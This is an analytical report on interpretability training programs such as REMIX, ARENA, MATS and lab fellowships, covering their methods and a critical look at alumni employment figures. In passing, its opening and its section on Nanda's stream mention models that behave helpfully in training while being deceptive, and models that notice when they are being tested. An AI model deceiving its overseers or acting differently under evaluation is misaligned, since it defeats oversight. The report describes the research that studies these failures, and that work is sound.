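# Where alumni of interpretability training programs went: AI labs, universities, new organizations and independent research

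## Which programs teach interpretability, and how do they work?

Mechanistic interpretability ("interpretability" for short) is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by working out the computations inside it. Training produces those computations as millions or billions of numbers, and an engineer can't tell from looking at them why the network gave one answer and not another. Interpretability attracts people who work on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. They hope it will help them detect deceptive models. Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory in Berkeley, explained in 2022 that two models might behave equally helpfully throughout training, one sincerely and the other deceptively, and that only a look inside could tell them apart.

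Since 2022, a few short fellowships and courses have taught interpretability to several hundred people, mostly as a way into safety work. They last weeks or months, and most offer a stipend and a mentor. Their alumni have gone to frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), universities, government institutes and new organizations. Some do independent research on grants. The best-known programs are Redwood's REMIX, which ran in the winter of 2022-23; MATS, the largest AI safety research fellowship; and ARENA, a coding bootcamp in London. Some labs now run their own fellowships.

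### What the work looks like

GPT-2-small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and it is small by current standards. When given the words "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", it predicts "Bob". A human reader can easily tell that Alice is giving the apple, so the other person must be receiving it. The model produces its prediction through arithmetic, and the researcher wants to find out which calculations lead to "Bob".

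Much of it happens in attention heads, components that each move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2-small has 144 of them. A simple way to find the heads that matter is to run the model on two versions of the sentence. In the second version Bob does the giving, so the right answer changes to "Alice". The researcher then reruns the first version, but replaces the output of a single head with what that head produced in the second. If the model still predicts "Bob" as confidently as before, the head probably isn't involved in this task. If its confidence falls, the researcher adds the head to a list. Testing all 144 heads this way takes minutes, but finding out what each head on the list does takes longer.

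Redwood Research had done this kind of analysis for the apple sentence and others like it. Roughly, some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others pass along the position of the repeated name, and heads near the end copy out the remaining name. But when the researchers removed the heads they thought were mainly responsible, the model did almost as well as before, because other heads changed their behaviour and compensated. The researchers could not explain how or why.

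A beginner can do projects like this one. The model fits on an ordinary computer, and free software such as TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's internal activity, handles most of the routine programming. The experiments are also unusually easy to control, because a researcher can rerun the same network as often as she likes, change one word of the input, and measure almost anything inside. Redwood asked its applicants for Python, a standard numerical library and linear algebra, but not for experience in interpretability. It was keen on people who had done empirical work in economics, biology or physics. It scheduled newcomers to reproduce parts of the apple-sentence result by the Friday of their first week.

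In Redwood Research's recruiting announcement, its chief technology officer, Buck Shlegeris, called this sort of project "streetlight interpretability", after the fallacy of searching only where the light is good. Researchers had picked these behaviours because they expected them to be easy to explain. When Redwood looked at how the model predicts "is" or "was", it found a huge number of small effects and no tidy mechanism, and Shlegeris guessed that most of what language models do is more like that. A good first project therefore teaches technique, but it is weak evidence that the technique will work on the models that people worry about.

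### REMIX

REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, was an attempt to do this work on a large scale. Redwood Research planned to bring 30 to 50 people to Berkeley for at least a month, most of them in December 2022 and January 2023. It promised to cover housing and travel and to pay people for their time, although the announcement didn't include a rate. Candidates took programming tests and had an interview.

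In the first week, participants worked in pairs through a set curriculum. On Monday they learned to analyze a network's internals with Redwood's software. On Tuesday they reproduced known results about induction heads, which continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. On Wednesday they tested an explanation of those heads. They then studied a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and finished with the apple sentence. After that they split into small groups. Each group tried to explain a behaviour, usually of GPT-2-small, and presented its explanation for the others to criticize.

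Redwood thought dozens of novices could produce reliable results because it had developed a method called causal scrubbing. The method tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by swapping internal activity that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. The researcher first writes down which parts of the network matter and which feature of the input each part responds to. The algorithm then replaces the activity of each of those parts with activity from a different input that shares the feature. For parts the explanation leaves out, it uses activity from randomly chosen inputs. The researcher then measures how much of the model's performance remains.

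If someone claims that a certain head's output encodes only the position of the repeated name, then swapping in the head's output from a sentence about Carol and Dave should make little difference, provided the repeated name is in the same position. If the model does much worse after the swap, the head's output also carried other information, so the claim is wrong or incomplete. Passing the test doesn't confirm an explanation, because the algorithm can only reject them. Redwood Research still expected the algorithm to make reviewing everyone's results much faster, and planned to require it for all serious research that participants sent to internal review.

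Redwood Research ran the program to produce research findings, but also to assess possible hires and to practise running a large joint project in case AI safety one day needed a huge one. Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably justify the money, but he saw strong reasons to doubt his estimate, and said the decision to run the program rested partly on training people and gaining experience.

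In March 2023, a group of anonymous critics published an assessment of Redwood that cited REMIX as an example of growing too fast. They wrote that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior staff, that many projects had too little research mentorship, and that the failures that followed were predictable and avoidable. They added that Redwood did not plan to continue this line of research for more than another six months, and asked whether the program could have been worth running even under optimistic assumptions.

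The headcount matches the range that Redwood had announced as its target, and may simply repeat it. The charge of thin mentoring is plausible, though it rests on private conversations and the critics named no failed project that an outsider could check. By their count, Redwood had between 6 and 15 full-time researchers over the preceding two years, which means at best two participants per researcher. That ratio alone doesn't show that mentoring was thin, since it is no worse than the one at MATS a year later, where about 20 mentors took 63 fellows. Stronger evidence is that Redwood had invited some participants to come early, learn the tools, and then lead teams and give research advice to the rest, so much of the mentoring was to come from people only a few weeks ahead of those they mentored.

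Redwood's chief executive replied to the critics publicly. He agreed that the laboratory's most important error had been trying to scale up too quickly, called it unforced, and said that people had warned him about it more than once. He did not accept all of the criticism, and wrote that causal scrubbing was Redwood's most significant output so far, more important than the better-known work on the apple sentence. His reply covered the organization's growth as a whole but did not address the criticism of the mentoring at REMIX.

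Redwood left interpretability for AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm. REMIX participants who wanted to continue interpretability work had to do so elsewhere.

### ARENA

REMIX modeled its first week on an earlier Redwood bootcamp in general machine learning, and ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is also based on that bootcamp. ARENA runs for about a month in London. Participants work through coding exercises in pairs, and one of the main parts of the curriculum covers the interpretability of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Other parts cover reinforcement learning and the testing of models, so ARENA alumni have studied interpretability but did not necessarily choose it.

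ARENA's exercises are free online, so they reach well beyond the people who attend. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, includes its tutorials in the folder of reference texts he gives applicants to his own program. ARENA teaches people to use the tools, but they usually need a fellowship to get a supervisor and produce a new result.

### MATS

MATS, which for some years stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, began in the winter of 2021-22. Its organizers choose established researchers as mentors, and each mentor chooses fellows (formerly called "scholars") to work on the mentor's own subject. The fellows under one mentor or team form a stream. MATS provides office space, housing and organizational support.

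In MATS's fifth round, in the winter of 2023-24, 429 people applied and 63 got in, according to the program's own review by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. One mentor took 2.6% of applicants and another took 33%. The main phase ran for ten weeks in Berkeley, from January to March 2024. The median fellow had two hours of a mentor's time each week. MATS also assigned research managers, who met fellows regularly to find out what was holding a project up and passed this on to the mentor. Every fellow had to hand in a research plan halfway through and gave a ten-minute talk at the end.

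A partner charity, AI Safety Support, offered stipends of $4,800 a month, or $30 an hour, down from $40 an hour the summer before. The lower rate made room for about 18 more fellows. MATS had asked its alumni what stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, and about a third said they would have come without one. Rocket and colleagues acknowledge that these alumni had already enjoyed the program, and the survey could not include people whom a low stipend had kept away.

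Fellows could then apply for an extension phase, from April to July, to turn their projects into publications. Fifty applied and MATS accepted 36, more than half of whom moved to an office in London. By this stage, fellows had less time with their mentors and were expected to plan what to do next.

Interpretability was a large part of that winter's cohort. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the closing presentations featured some kind of interpretability, and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. In the discussion beneath the review, a commenter speaking for MATS said that 44% of fellows worked on interpretability, which would be about 28 of the 63. The two counts are compatible because a fellow whose main subject is something else can still give a talk that features interpretability. That winter was not typical, since about a fifth of the final projects in summer 2023 involved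 mechanistic interpretability.

MATS thought the winter cohort's share of mechanistic interpretability was too high. It had roughly 60 places in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers, so its choice of mentors could tilt the whole field towards one kind of work. For the next round it planned to cut that share to make room for evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do), scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more able than themselves) and control. The range of subjects has widened considerably since then. MATS's web page for Neel Nanda's stream also lists Winter 2027 streams in policy, biosecurity, systems security and founding organizations. Interpretability fellows are probably a smaller part of MATS now than they were in early 2024, so outcome figures for the whole program represent them less well.

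### Neel Nanda's stream

Nanda's stream is the closest thing to a dedicated school of interpretability. Unlike most of MATS, it has a long entrance test, which is itself a course. The round he opened in August 2025 went as follows.

Applicants chose a problem in mechanistic interpretability and spent about 12 hours on it, with a limit of 20, plus up to two more hours for a summary. They could read as much as they liked beforehand. Nanda wanted them to state a hypothesis about a model, give evidence for and against it, and explain both clearly. His ideal application would teach him something. He encouraged applicants to use language models for coding and writing because working researchers would use them too. He set such a demanding task to judge applicants on the research they did for it rather than on their past record. He said that five of the eight fellows who reached the final phase of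 the previous round had done little or no interpretability before.

About 32 applicants would then enter an online exploration phase, from the end of September to the end of October. They spent the first three weeks preparing part-time through talks, papers, and small projects lasting a few days, and the last two working in pairs on a full-time research sprint. Nanda chose about eight of the 32, largely based on how they did in the sprint.

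Those eight would spend 12 weeks in Berkeley, from January to March 2026. Each pair worked towards a paper and got an hour and a half of Nanda's time a week. Participants received a stipend in both phases and help with housing in the second. Afterwards, fellows could extend their stay in the program by three to twelve months to finish the paper and sometimes write another.

Nanda thinks supervisors mostly contribute research taste, which means judging which problem to pick, when to drop it, and which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. He thinks students develop this taste slowly because they get so little feedback from research, whereas an experienced person can share theirs in a short meeting. The fellows do the rest themselves. That makes 90 minutes a week more defensible than it sounds, but the arrangement is hard for beginners, and he warned applicants that the exploration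 phase was unstructured, competitive and, for some people, very stressful. Most of its events were also in the early evening in Britain, which was inconvenient for people in Asia.

The basic structure predates 2025. Rocket and colleagues report that in the winter of 2023-24, Nanda set a task of about ten hours, took 30 people into a five-week online phase and advanced ten of them. During those weeks, trainees watched him do research live and joined reading groups on papers including the apple-sentence study. Money was tighter then, with 24 trainees receiving $4,800 for the phase and 15 others taking part without a stipend.

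Three quarters of the people who enter the exploration phase therefore never reach the in-person program, so what they gain from it matters to any count of who "trained" with Nanda. He reports that in the round before the one he was advertising, five of those who went no further found other mentors within MATS, and he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects. The median participant rated the phase as worth 1.5 to 2.5 times what they would otherwise have done with the time. Nanda gave these figures while recruiting applicants, and the last is a guess by people who had just finished, but the exploration phase is still clearly more than a test.

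The content has changed more than the format. REMIX participants set out to explain a behaviour completely, head by head. Nanda has grown pessimistic about that goal since mid-2024, and MATS describes his approach for the Winter 2027 cohort as "pragmatic". He considers what still has to go right before AI matches human abilities across the board, then picks the parts that researchers can study on today's models. Fellows might look for signs of deception, work out why a model did something alarming, or stop a model from noticing that it is being tested. They use whichever method suits the problem. That can be REMIX's kind of close analysis, or it can be reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and altering a line to see what changes.

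Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows so far, and they did not all learn the same skills. A fellow from 2023 most likely spent the program studying the internals of a small neural network. A fellow who joins his stream now could finish a good project without examining a network's internals at all, and would still count as an interpretability alumnus.

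## How many alumni went where, and how far can the figures be trusted?

When MATS invited applications in autumn 2025, it claimed that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It said more than 200 of them were at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the British government's AI Security Institute, several nonprofits "and more". It also claimed that 10% of the pre-2025 alumni had co-founded start-ups that were still active. By October 2026, MATS was claiming on its website that 75% of alumni from before 2026 were working in "AI alignment, transparency, and security".

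MATS published both percentages without explaining how it got them. Readers can't tell whether its staff looked alumni up or asked them, what they counted as safety work, or whether they counted fellows still on a MATS stipend in the extension phase as working. The list of employers doesn't show how many alumni joined frontier labs, because it combines companies such as OpenAI with a government institute and nonprofits. Both percentages cover the whole program, not just interpretability.

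### Is 75% a fall from 80%?

The later group contains everyone in the earlier one, plus the people who finished during 2025. The percentage can therefore drop without anyone leaving the field.

MATS doesn't give the size of either group, but its other publications allow a rough estimate. About 157 people took part in the first four programs, 63 in the fifth, and 98 in summer 2025. Around the end of 2025, MATS put its total at 446 fellows. If the two remaining programs were equal in size, about 280 people finished before 2025 and about 165 in 2025.

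If 80% of the older group still work in safety but only two thirds of the newer group do, perhaps because some are still looking for jobs, the combined share is 75% even though no one has left. It is also 75% if the older group's share has fallen to 72% and the newer group's is 80%. MATS would have to count the pre-2025 alumni again to show which happened. MATS also described the field differently in its second count, which may have changed who qualified.

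MATS sometimes omits the cut-off date. In one announcement of its summer 2026 program, it wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, without saying when they had finished. It kept the words "graduated before 2025" when it advertised the same program on an academic mailing list. The omission makes a fairly small difference, because 80% of all 446 fellows would be about 357 people, and the later figure of 75% would be about 335.

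The 10% for founders, roughly 28 people on the estimate above, is a share of people, so three co-founders of one company count three times. MATS also uses "start-up" broadly. One of its examples is Timaeus, which a founder had described to MATS in 2024 as a research organization. The percentage covers only "active" founders, which excludes anyone whose organization had closed, so it can't show how often these ventures fail.

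### The 2024 alumni survey

MATS has published much more detail about its surveys. In early to mid 2024, 72 alumni of the first four programs, 46% of those eligible, completed a questionnaire about their careers. MATS reported that 78% of them were working on alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. That figure is made up of 49% who had a job or internship in alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently, so more than a third of those working on alignment had no employer for that work.

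In the same survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who shared details, 64% had accepted an offer. Alumni mostly thought MATS had helped, with 49% saying it had improved their research or technical skills and 38% saying it had given them career capital that an employer could recognize. These are the alumni's own judgments, and they can't show who would have been hired without MATS.

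MATS counted one respondent, or 1.4%, as working on capabilities (making AI systems more able or cheaper to train). It had originally published 7%, or five people, but then removed two who hadn't completed the program in the period the survey covered and two who first answered in September 2024, after it had gathered the data for its statistics. Including the two late respondents would have made the figure 3 of 74, or 4.1%. MATS left them out because several other alumni had also answered late, and adding only those two would have skewed the result. That is a fair reason, but with so few people, including or excluding two responses can triple the percentage. A commenter speaking for MATS later gave a much higher share, one capabilities role for every eight in safety.

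A reader asked MATS how many of its alumni had taken any kind of job at a lab. MATS replied that members of labs' safety teams had generally chosen the survey's alignment category, and that some had also chosen capabilities. The survey therefore didn't show how many alumni had taken lab jobs. MATS added that the survey data was incomplete, so it was separately researching where each alumnus had gone and would share the results. The 80% figure may come from that research, though MATS didn't say so when it advertised the figure.

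### The spring 2024 extension

MATS more closely followed the 36 fellows from the winter 2023-24 cohort who stayed on for the extension phase, which ended on July 25, 2024. Many of them probably worked on interpretability, given how common it was that winter. Sixteen people, most of them based in London, completed a survey near the end of the extension. Eighteen then answered a follow-up survey or gave an interview, and the data runs to early December 2024.

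MATS reported that 61% of "scholars" were working full-time on AI safety within about five months of the program and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The remaining 17% had no job or funding. Elsewhere in the same retrospective, MATS identified the 17% as three of the 18 people who answered, which implies that the other two groups had 11 and four people.

It also broke the results down by occupation:

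- six people (33%) were doing independent research
- four (22%) were pursuing a PhD
- one (6%) worked at a technical safety organization
- one (6%) was building skills in industry, outside AI safety
- three (17%) were unemployed.

One more had co-founded a safety organization, Decode Research, which leaves two people unexplained. In another passage, MATS put about 17% at established organizations, which would be three people rather than one. The passages are consistent if two of the three worked for employers that weren't safety organizations, and one of those two could be a fellow who took a technical job at a frontier lab outside its safety work. MATS doesn't explain the difference. Either way, most of the 11 people working full-time on safety must have been independent researchers or PhD students, because so few of the 18 had been hired by anyone.

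Most of these fellows had wanted to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to and succeeded. Several had tried and failed, and at least one who had aimed for a lab was unemployed. The fellow who did join a lab was not working on safety. Other plans worked out a little better. Two people got their first choice of starting or continuing a PhD, one founded the organization they had planned, and one was hired by a safety organization and credited MATS for it.

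Fellows had expected some of these difficulties. In the survey near the end of the extension, most respondents worried about whether they were technically ready, citing top labs that ask for three to five years of engineering experience. They also thought there were too few safety jobs for the people who wanted them. Between 30% and 50% raised visas or location as a concern, and those from outside the United States did so consistently. Respondents' median confidence in their career plans was 6.5 out of 10.

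MATS described the unemployment as a partial failure of its own arrangements for people leaving the program, and named causes including weak backup plans and gaps in technical skill. Because MATS depends on donors and applicants, it has little reason to exaggerate unfavorable results, so these deserve more trust than a percentage in an advertisement.

These are still early results from a small group. MATS acknowledged that careers often take longer to settle, and a fellow who was turned down in autumn 2024 may well have joined a lab in 2025. The retrospective is also inconsistent in places. It gives the time since the program as three months in one passage and about five in others, though the dates imply a little over four. About 75% of the fellows had published their work in some form, but MATS says in one place that 57% of those had a paper accepted at a conference, and in another that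 57% of the whole cohort had published a peer-reviewed paper. If the first statement is right, the share of the whole cohort is about 43%.

### The 2025 survey

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned web analysis from 2026, gives results for 106 of them, grouped by the latest part of the program they had attended. Depending on the group, 83% to 100% of respondents were at an AI safety organization and 50% to 100% were at a frontier lab. Across all 106 people, that works out to about 95% at safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs.

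The two columns overlap. Some overlap is reasonable, since a person on Anthropic's safety team might tick both boxes, but that can't explain the figures for the newest fellows. Thirty-three respondents came from the summer 2025 program or its extension, and were still fellows or had barely finished when MATS sent the survey. The table lists 31 of them as being at a frontier lab. It is hard to believe they were all employees, so the column may record something else, such as where their mentors worked.

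The row for the spring 2024 extension has a similar problem. It contains four people, all listed at both a safety organization and a frontier lab. They could all have moved to labs after MATS's follow-up in late 2024, but four people out of 36 are a poor basis for concluding that the group's outcomes had changed.

The commentary in *Where do MATS alumni go?* also doesn't match its own tables. It puts the share of alumni at safety organizations at "50–80%+", although no group in the table is below 83%. It ranks professional connections and a stronger résumé above skills as the benefits alumni named most, but in the table better research or technical skills come first with 32 mentions, ahead of the résumé with 30 and connections with 24. It does warn that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and that the results are best treated as an upper bound. The employment columns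 aren't reliable even as an upper bound, and shouldn't be used to estimate how many alumni work at labs.

### What the missing answers could change

A better analysis of the 2025 survey would still leave out most alumni. Suppose that 123 of 446 fellows reply to a survey, and 90% of those who reply, or 111 people, work in safety. The true share among all fellows could then be anywhere from about 25% (111 of 446), if none of the 323 who didn't reply work in safety, to about 97% (434 of 446), if all of them do.

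Neither extreme is likely. If 60% of the people who didn't reply work in safety, the overall share is about 68%. For the overall share to reach 80%, about 76% of them would have to work in safety. There is some reason to expect a lower number, since people who have left AI safety have less reason to complete a form for MATS, and people without a job may not want to say so. But researchers who are busy at a lab may also ignore the form.

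The same calculation gives wide limits for the two surveys that MATS carried out in 2024:

| Survey | Replies | Share in safety work among those who replied | Possible share for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first four programs | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36% to 90% |
| MATS, spring 2024 extension | 18 of 36 | 61%, full-time | 31% to 81% |

MATS could narrow these limits by looking up the people who didn't answer, many of whom list their employer online. One introductory AI safety course looked up all 342 of its participants and also sent them a survey. A little over a third were working roughly full-time on safety, compared with about 5% when they were accepted. MATS gives no starting figure to go with its 80%, so we can't tell how many of those people were working on safety before they arrived.

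### A count from outside the programs

The largest outside count covers 647 people from nine fellowships in AI safety and policy. Its compiler went through the profiles of alumni and current participants by hand, and used AI tools to extract some of the information. MATS accounts for 218 of them, about half of its fellows at the end of 2025. The figures for the nine programs add up to 665, presumably because some people attended more than one.

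The dataset is strongest on how people move between fellowships, because fellowships usually appear on a CV and require little interpretation. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, including a few who did both. At MATS, 15.1% had done another fellowship first and only 6.9% did one later, so people seem more likely to finish there than to go on to another fellowship. At ERA, another of the nine, 9.5% had done one first and 20.2% did one later.

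Few people moved directly between MATS and the more introductory programs. The compiler found 13 who had moved between MATS and SPAR (a part-time research program), nine between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and seven between MATS and ARENA. Even if all seven had gone from ARENA to MATS, they would be about 3% of the MATS fellows in the dataset. Most MATS fellows evidently did not enter interpretability through a coding bootcamp followed by a fellowship, though that is a natural route.

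The compiler doubted that it was efficient for more than a tenth of fellows to go on to another fellowship. One reader disagreed, saying that a career change might take some people six months instead of three. Repeat fellowships can also lead to double counting when the programs' results are added up. If someone attends SPAR, then MATS, and then gets a job in AI safety, both programs can count a success although the field has gained one person. A fellow on a second stipend might also be counted as working in the field without having found a job.

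The dataset is much weaker on employment. The compiler worked quickly, judged by eye what counted as AI safety work without a formal definition, and warned that the results show only a rough direction. The same caution applies to the estimate that 4.5% of the fellows worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. The proportion who had stayed in AI safety was very close to the one MATS published, which makes it less likely that MATS simply picked a flattering number. This is still weak support, because both counts could rest on a generous view of what safety work is, and people who leave the field may be harder to find or classify.

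### No census of interpretability alumni

Nobody appears to have published a census of interpretability alumni, for MATS or across programs. None of the datasets above tracks REMIX participants, and the outside count includes ARENA only for people who also did another fellowship before or after it. MATS noted in 2024 that interest in mechanistic interpretability was common among survey respondents who were continuing with research, but gave no number. Neel Nanda's count of his former fellows at labs covers only one stream.

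MATS's 80% is not a reliable estimate of the missing figure for interpretability fellows. They may do better than average at finding work because several frontier labs have interpretability teams, or worse because so many people trained in the subject at the same time. The spring 2024 extension comes closest to testing this. If 44% of the group worked on interpretability, as in the cohort it came from, that is about 16 of the 36 fellows, and about eight of the 18 who answered the follow-up. MATS didn't report their results separately.

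## Who joined the safety teams of frontier labs, and how were they hired?

In August 2025, Neel Nanda told applicants to his stream that seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. He had mentored 50 junior researchers over the previous three years, so the share was about 14%. Nobody else seems to have published a count of lab hires for interpretability fellows alone.

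The 50 probably includes the eight fellows who were still in Nanda's summer program and hadn't had a chance to take a job. Without them, the share is seven of 42, or about 17%. The 50 may also include people he supervised outside MATS. Nanda left anyone who had joined a lab to do other safety work out of the seven, so the share of his former fellows with any kind of job at a lab could be well above 17%.

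Nanda doesn't appear to have updated the count. A new count might not be much higher even if more of his former fellows now work at labs, because some have moved from interpretability to other safety work.

### Four careers

Nanda named one of the seven, Arthur Conmy. Conmy finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2022 and went to Redwood Research, where he co-wrote the apple-sentence study with four others. He joined MATS in 2023. An older CV of his also lists independent research that year and an internship at Conjecture, an AI safety start-up in London.

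Conmy, Callum McDougall and Cody Rushing worked with Nanda on a single attention head that makes GPT-2-small less likely to repeat a word that has already appeared. Google DeepMind hired Conmy as a research engineer later that year. The paper on the attention head wasn't published at a workshop until 2024, so its acceptance can't have got him the job. But Nanda had seen him work, and he had other research to show, including a paper on automating the search for the parts of a network behind a given behaviour. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, selected that paper as a spotlight in 2023. McDougall was later the first author of a Google DeepMind technical paper.

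By August 2025 Conmy was leading Google DeepMind's applied interpretability team. MATS describes him as one of the core engineers who first added probes to the deployed versions of Gemini, the company's main model. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input and estimates, for example, whether the user is asking for something harmful. In June 2026 Conmy described his job as post-training to better align Gemini. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. He has since moved to Anthropic, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, which gives no date.

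Wes Gurnee took longer to reach a lab. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee* page, he was in the winter 2022-23 cohort under Nanda, where he looked for ways to extract concepts from superposition. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Gurnee went on to finish a PhD at MIT, working partly with MATS fellows from later cohorts, and then joined Anthropic's interpretability team.

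Josh Engels also came from MIT, where he was a PhD student in the physicist Max Tegmark's group. MATS's *Joshua Engels* page lists him as a mentor and a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team. It doesn't mention that he was a fellow, but Nanda named Engels in his announcement as one of his own former fellows.

Bilal Chughtai appears to have been a MATS fellow in summer 2022, because MATS lists a paper he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Nanda among that cohort's results. The paper tested whether different networks learn the same mechanism when trained on the same mathematical task, and the evidence was mixed. When Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* in January 2025, Chughtai was at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception. His profile on the website of the nonprofit FAR.AI now lists his employer as Google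 DeepMind. If he was a fellow in 2022, he joined Google DeepMind at least two and a half years later.

None of the four appears to have gone straight from a first interpretability project to a frontier lab. Nanda cited Conmy and Engels as fellows who had arrived with several good interpretability papers and still thought he had helped them. Gurnee had a doctorate by the time Anthropic hired him, and Chughtai had experience at a nonprofit. These four are easy to trace because they publish a lot, so they are probably more accomplished than the average fellow who joins a lab. Their careers show that the program can be part of a route to a lab, but not how much difference it made.

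### From a mentor to an offer

Labs don't publish their reasons for hiring individual people, so the usual route has to be inferred from careers like these and from interviews with employers.

Hiring through these programs starts with mentors who already work at the labs. For its Winter 2027 program, MATS advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A fellow in one of their streams works for the mentor for 12 weeks, or much longer with an extension. Few other applicants get that much attention from a lab employee before an interview.

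The fellow then needs a result that other people can check. Nanda said in 2025 that all his recent final-phase fellows had published their projects as co-first authors at NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML, the three leading machine learning conferences. That is a strong record for people who were often new to the subject. But his fellows work in pairs on a problem he helped choose, so a reader can't tell from the paper which of them designed the experiments or how much of the judgment was Nanda's.

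In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. The strongest evidence in a candidate's favour was that the employer, or someone whose judgment the employer trusted, had worked with them directly. This counted for more than credentials, interviews or publications because employers had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, and a bad hire would use up time they couldn't replace. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since professors tend to call all their students brilliant, but a mentor who has supervised dozens of fellows can say how one compares with the rest.

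Even applicants with good references need a lab to have an open position. Some of the larger organizations told MATS that they could have supervised more people but didn't have permission to add the positions. Labs also advertise jobs publicly, as in a notice among Nanda's posts for several jobs on Google DeepMind's safety team. A former fellow may well fill in the same form as everyone else, but has the advantage of someone on the team who can vouch for them.

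Alumni who join labs can then mentor newer fellows, as Conmy and Engels both do at MATS. Conmy promises in his MATS profile to interview people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda doesn't take himself, so someone who narrowly misses a place with Nanda at Google DeepMind can end up working for Conmy at Anthropic. Engels and Nanda, who both work at Google DeepMind, have also written up research with two fellows from the early 2026 cohort, Daria Ivanova and Riya Tyagi.

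Several employers said that a three-month fellowship is often too short for them to distinguish a researcher who can work alone from one who does well under close supervision. Some wanted longer trials, while others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but would produce much less research.

MATS has an interest in finding that employers rely on fellowships, and it described the interviews as a collection of impressions, not a quantitative study. But employers commonly prefer people they have worked with, and the careers above fit that pattern. The failures fit it too, since MATS found no clear case of anyone in its spring 2024 extension who had planned to join a lab and succeeded, although most of those fellows had published something.

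### The labs' own fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program removes most of these steps because the future employer runs it. For the pilot, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people for six months and match them with its own researchers. The program now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025.

Candidates for Anthropic's fellowship provide references, take technical assessments, interview, and discuss research with the selectors. Anthropic's researchers then pitch projects, and fellows choose among them. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows mostly work with open models and public interfaces rather than Anthropic's internal systems.

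One of the best-known projects was in interpretability. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with two mentors from Anthropic, built free software for making attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the internal steps that led a model to a particular output. Researchers can use the software to trace a behaviour in a supported model, then change an internal feature and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

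Anthropic has published more than one figure for how many fellows it hires. When it advertised the May and July 2026 cohorts, it said that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial summary of an Anthropic announcement, reports that over 40% of the first cohort joined the company. If that cohort was the planned size, this would mean at least five to seven people. Anthropic now says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined the company to work full-time on safety.

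The lower percentage doesn't show that Anthropic has become less willing to hire fellows, because some people turn down offers and the newer figure covers a much larger group. If all 200 fellows had finished, 35% would be about 70 people. The real number is probably lower, because the 200 seems to include current fellows. Still, Anthropic has almost certainly hired many more people through its own fellowship than the seven that Nanda counted across all the labs.

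Besides interpretability, the program covers AI security, control, model welfare and other subjects, and Anthropic hasn't said how many of the people it hired had worked on interpretability. The program also looks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time job at Anthropic, while a MATS fellow may want to finish a PhD or start an organization. For that reason alone, one would expect labs to hire a larger share of its participants than of MATS fellows.

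Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for fellows, who must already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, but it does sponsor them for many of its employees. A researcher from India or Brazil could therefore be eligible for a job at Anthropic but not for the fellowship, the program that most directly leads to one.

OpenAI is running its first Safety Fellowship from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, so there are no results yet. OpenAI announced the program in April 2026, promising fellows a monthly stipend, computing support and mentors from its staff, and asking applicants for references. Fellows receive credits for OpenAI's public interface but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI described the program as support for independent research and a way to develop "the next generation of talent", and didn't mention job offers. The listed priority areas include evaluations,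 robustness and agent oversight but not interpretability, although OpenAI left the list open.

A fellowship can lead to a lab job only if the lab has a safety team that is hiring. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* reports that OpenAI announced the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into the company. According to the investigation, OpenAI had dissolved both its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and its team on readiness for human-level AI. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI created the fellowship in response. It will be clearer after February whether OpenAI hires any of the fellows.

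### What the labs want

MATS had asked employers about their needs once before, in 31 interviews in the winter and spring of 2024. It sorted researchers into three rough types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly, learn from the results and choose sensible next ones. "Connectors" come up with new research directions, and "amplifiers" mainly make other researchers more productive, often as managers.

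The safety teams at frontier labs most wanted experienced iterators with a strong background in machine learning. They had long lists of experiments they lacked the time to run, and more questions they had not yet turned into experiments. They also set a very high standard for software engineering, because new hires had to work in an enormous internal codebase.

That is a problem for a fellow who has spent three months working on GPT-2-small. The work teaches how to design experiments and interpret results, which is most of what an iterator does, but it offers little practice in changing code that hundreds of other people depend on. The fellows in the spring 2024 extension who worried about their lack of engineering experience seem to have been right about the job market.

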